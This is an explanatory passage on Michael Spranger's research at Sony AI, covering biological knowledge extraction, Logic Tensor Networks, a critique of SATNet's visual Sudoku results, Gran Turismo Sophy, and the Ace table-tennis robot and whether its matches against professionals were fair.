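Around 2015, in Tokyo, Spranger began working on extracting knowledge from biology papers. With Sucheendra Palaniappan and Samik Ghosh, he converted statements about genes and proteins into models of biological pathways, the chains of reactions by which cells work.

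With Uchenna Akujuobi, Xiangliang Zhang and others, he then moved from collecting known connections to predicting new ones. Sony AI's profile of him lists two papers on this from 2020 and a summary of one of them from 2023. The team's programs follow how connections between diseases, drugs and genes develop over time, and suggest pairs that may prove to be connected. Papers report the connections researchers find and rarely those they rule out, so if no paper links a drug to a disease, there may be no link, or nobody may have looked. One of the 2020 papers therefore treats such pairs as unknown instead of as unconnected.

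He also worked with Kana Maruyama on programs that suggest ingredients to cooks, which fits Sony AI's early interest in gastronomy.

### Giving logic degrees of truth

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn well from examples, with logic programs, which follow explicit rules exactly. Neural networks are hard to give rules to, and logic programs can't use pictures or measurements until somebody turns them into symbols.

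Logic Tensor Networks are one way to combine neural networks with logic. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez proposed the method in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), before Spranger was involved. He later joined them and first author Samy Badreddine on a fuller account, *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2022.

The method represents each object as a set of numbers. A predicate such as "is a cat" becomes a function, often a neural network, that takes those numbers and returns a value between 0 and 1. A higher value means greater confidence that the statement is true. This is a form of grounding, similar to how Spranger's robots scored objects for the word "left".

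Suppose we want a system to respect the rule "if a picture shows a cat, it shows an animal". In this invented example, it gives one picture 0.9 for "cat" (a) and only 0.4 for "animal" (b). A common formula for the truth of "if A, then B" is:

truth = 1 − a + ab

The rule is therefore true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.36 = 0.46. Training adjusts the networks to raise that number. If the value for "animal" rises to 0.95, the truth of the rule rises to 0.955, and the system has learned something about animals from a picture that nobody labelled "animal".

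The system could also satisfy the rule by treating the picture as not showing a cat. Lowering "cat" to 0.1 and leaving "animal" at 0.4 gives the rule a truth value of 0.94. Developers therefore also train the system on labelled examples, treating each label as another statement that should be true. To score a rule about every picture, the program takes a kind of average over all of them.

Badreddine and Spranger extended the logic in 2021 to cover aggregate functions, which summarise a group of values. Their paper has only two authors, which is good evidence that Spranger took part in the technical work. Other researchers have also used the method. *sLTN* (2026), an extension of it, cites applications to medical images, music recommendation and checking bids in public procurement.

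### Why a Sudoku program had not learned to read

With Logic Tensor Networks, a person has to write the rules. In 2019 another group presented SATNet, a neural-network layer that learns rules from examples. The work won an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference. SATNet searches for the combination of true and false values that satisfies as many of the learned logical conditions as possible. For Sudoku it uses 729 values, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells.

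SATNet's most striking result was on "visual" Sudoku, in which the digits are handwritten images. It solved 63.2% of puzzles that were not in its training data. Its developers put the best possible score at 74.8%, because their image reader identified 99.2% of digits correctly and an average puzzle starts with 36.2 digits (0.992³⁶·² ≈ 0.748).

In a 2020 conference paper, *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues found that the training gave the program part of the answer. The program compared its finished grid with the correct solution in every cell, including those filled in at the start. The solution for those cells is the digit in the image, so the comparison taught the image reader which digit each image showed. When the researchers left those cells out of the comparison, the score on visual Sudoku fell to 0%, while the score on ordinary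 Sudoku, with the digits supplied as symbols, stayed at 97.6%.

Even with the leaked labels, eight of SATNet's ten training runs failed completely, and the average score over all ten was 11.9%. SATNet could learn the rules of Sudoku, but it couldn't learn what the images stood for without help. Spranger's robots had the same problem, and pointing helped them with it.

The researchers also devised an easier test, in which a system has to match each handwritten digit to one of ten outputs. An ordinary neural network averaged 72.1% accuracy. With some settings SATNet did little better than guessing, but careful tuning raised its accuracy to 99.1%. One change made the image reader learn more slowly than the logic layer.

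Others later overcame the failure. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021), by Topan and colleagues, reached results comparable to the original ones without using the leaked labels. According to *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023), that version solved none of a harder set of puzzles. The 2023 paper presents a different model that solved 93.5% of the original visual puzzles. That is well above the supposed limit of 74.8%, probably because a model can use the rules of Sudoku to correct a digit it has misread.

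Oscar Chang, first author on the 2020 paper, did the work as an intern at Sony AI. Spranger is listed last, a position often given to the supervisor. Sony AI's profile lists Spranger first, so its publication list doesn't reliably show who did most of the work on a paper.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn more reward. The program tries to maximise the total reward it can expect:

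G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Many systems train two networks together. The policy chooses the actions, and the critic predicts the total reward that will follow. The policy can learn from these predictions long before a race or a rally ends.

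Gran Turismo Sophy used this approach to learn to race in Gran Turismo, a realistic driving game. It practised on PlayStation 4 consoles, gaining reward for progress around the track and losing it for leaving the course or causing collisions. Besides driving fast, it had to overtake and block other cars without breaking the rules of fair driving.

In July 2021 four Sophy cars raced against four of the best human players. Sophy was faster when driving alone, but the humans won the team contest by 86 points to 70. Sony AI then improved the program, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. The paper on Sophy appeared in *Nature* in February 2022, with Pete Wurman as first author. Spranger is listed second to last, between Peter Stone and Hiroaki Kitano. His place among the organisation's leaders suggests that he had a senior role and didn't work on the program daily.

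In 2021 he also co-wrote a study with Ryuji Imamura, Takuma Seno and Kenta Kawamoto on driving from the image on the screen, as a human player does. The strongest existing racing program didn't use images. In March 2023 Spranger announced that Sony AI and the game's studio, Polyphony Digital, had released Sophy to players of Gran Turismo 7 worldwide. The same year he, Wurman and Stone wrote a short article in *Science* on how games help AI research.

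### Cheaper training and fairer images

Spranger has written at least five papers with Lingjuan Lyu, a researcher at Sony AI, mostly about training or adapting AI systems with less computing power, memory or data. One reason for this work, given in a 2025 paper on image generators, is that as systems grow, only organisations with very large computers can develop them. The team looked for a way to train an image generator from scratch on a small budget.

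Alice Xiang led Sony AI's best-known work on fairness, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom consented to the use of their pictures. Developers can use it to check whether a vision system works equally well for different people. Xiang's team found that some existing systems were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", partly because their hairstyles vary more. Spranger had argued in 2021 that biased data were not the main problem, so the project is better evidence of the range of research under him than of his own ideas.

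### Ace, the table-tennis robot

Ace is a one-armed robot that plays table tennis against people on a standard table under the official rules. In *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot*, Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026) describe it as, to their knowledge, the first real-world autonomous system that can compete with elite players. Earlier robots mostly faced beginners or amateurs, often with modified rules or equipment, according to the journal's press notice (Nature Asia, *Robotics*, 2026).

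Peter Dürr is the first author and led the project. Spranger is the last of the 49 authors, after Kitano, Wurman and Stone, which fits his account that he helped start the project.

A ball in a professional match can travel faster than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second. Spin bends its flight and changes how it bounces, so a robot that tracks only the ball's position will often mispredict its path. Ace's nine ordinary cameras photograph the ball 200 times a second, and the software combines their views to locate it to within millimetres. The software measures spin by following the markings on the ball's surface with three event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness. Moving mirrors keep the ball in the sensors' view.

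Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds to react to what it sees, and about half of that is spent on perception. Sony AI says elite human players take roughly 230 milliseconds. At a steady 20 metres a second, a ball travels 40 centimetres in Ace's reaction time and 4.6 metres in a person's. Because the table is only 2.74 metres long, a human player has to anticipate where a fast ball will go, while Ace can respond to its actual path.

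Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation. The simulated rallies began from situations the team had recorded in human play, according to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, and the robot also practised against itself. During training, the critic, which evaluated the policy's choices, received perfect information about the simulated ball that no real sensor could provide. The policy received only imperfect readings like those it would get on a real court. The critic's feedback helped the policy learn to combine those readings and anticipate the ball's path. A version of this method had worked in Sophy, but Dürr doubted that it would work for a physical robot until he saw the results.

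The robot does not use the critic in real matches. The team transferred the policy to the robot without further training there, which required a very accurate simulation. The simulation still has faults. Hard smashes against strong opponents showed that it overestimated air resistance on fast balls, so a shot that landed on the simulated table could fly past the end of the real one.

The arm has two sliding joints, six rotating joints, and a cup that holds the ball for one-handed serves. Sony AI custom-built it from light parts that vibrate little.

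### How good is Ace?

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average, and two professionals. It won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, though it won one game. Sony AI (2026) also reports that Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs. It returned more than 75% of balls with spin of up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second, which is less than half of what the best players can produce.

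Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, an assessment by an engineer at Nottingham Trent University, notes that the professionals exploited Ace's limited reach and speed and its trouble with deceptive shots. In December 2025 Ace beat two more elite players and one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) then gives results against eight current or former ranked professionals:

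| Opponent | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 17 February | Women's 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 26 February | Women's 32 | 75% | No |
| Ono | 4 March | Men's 296 | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | 18 March | Women's 32 | 100% | No |
| Okano | 18 March | Men's 179 | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 25 March | Women's 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 25 March | Men's 99 | 33.3% | Yes |
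| Igarashi | 25 March | Men's 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 21 April | Women's 5 | 100% | Yes |

Sony AI concludes that Ace can consistently beat professionals. The results support this for the women it played, including Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, but not for the men. Ace lost every match to Ono and most of its matches to Ryuzaki, and won only half against Igarashi. Hirano thought Ace might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, though the estimate for men looks generous.

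All eight players also had no experience with Ace when they first played it. Hirano said she couldn't play mind games with it or tell from its movements where the ball would go. Experience might help people find its weaknesses, although Shiomi did worse on her second visit than her first.

Since 2025, Sony AI had doubled the size of the policy and made the critic about eight times larger. It had also replaced a collection of policies with a single one that could combine three directions with three kinds of spin. A new reward encouraged the robot to move early to where it would meet the ball. Engineers had removed more than 4 kilograms from the robot, fitted stronger motors and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. The match results don't show how much each change contributed.

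### Was it a fair contest?

John Billingsley, a retired engineering professor who helped start robot table-tennis contests in 1983, thinks Ace's equipment gives it too big an advantage. In an email quoted in *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), he says he doesn't want to belittle the achievement, but that Sony had "gone at the task mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". He argues that a person with two eyes stands little chance against a machine that can see everything.

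Spranger tells O'Brien in the same report that the team deliberately kept Ace's speed and reach close to those of a skilled athlete. He says it would be easy to build a machine that hit the ball too fast for anyone to return, but the aim was to win through decisions, tactics and skill. The later matches partly support this account, since Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals and with less spin than their best shots.

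But Spranger's answer is about how Ace moves, while Billingsley's main complaint is about how it sees. Ace has twelve sensors around the court and reacts about eleven times faster than a person, which must account for some of its success. Stone also acknowledges that most of the learning went into individual strokes and that tactics and match strategy still need work. Billingsley's objection is therefore a reason not to treat Ace's wins as proof that it makes better decisions than its opponents. It is a much weaker objection to Ace as a demonstration of fast robotics, since Dürr sees the custom sensors and arm as part of what sets Ace apart from earlier robots.
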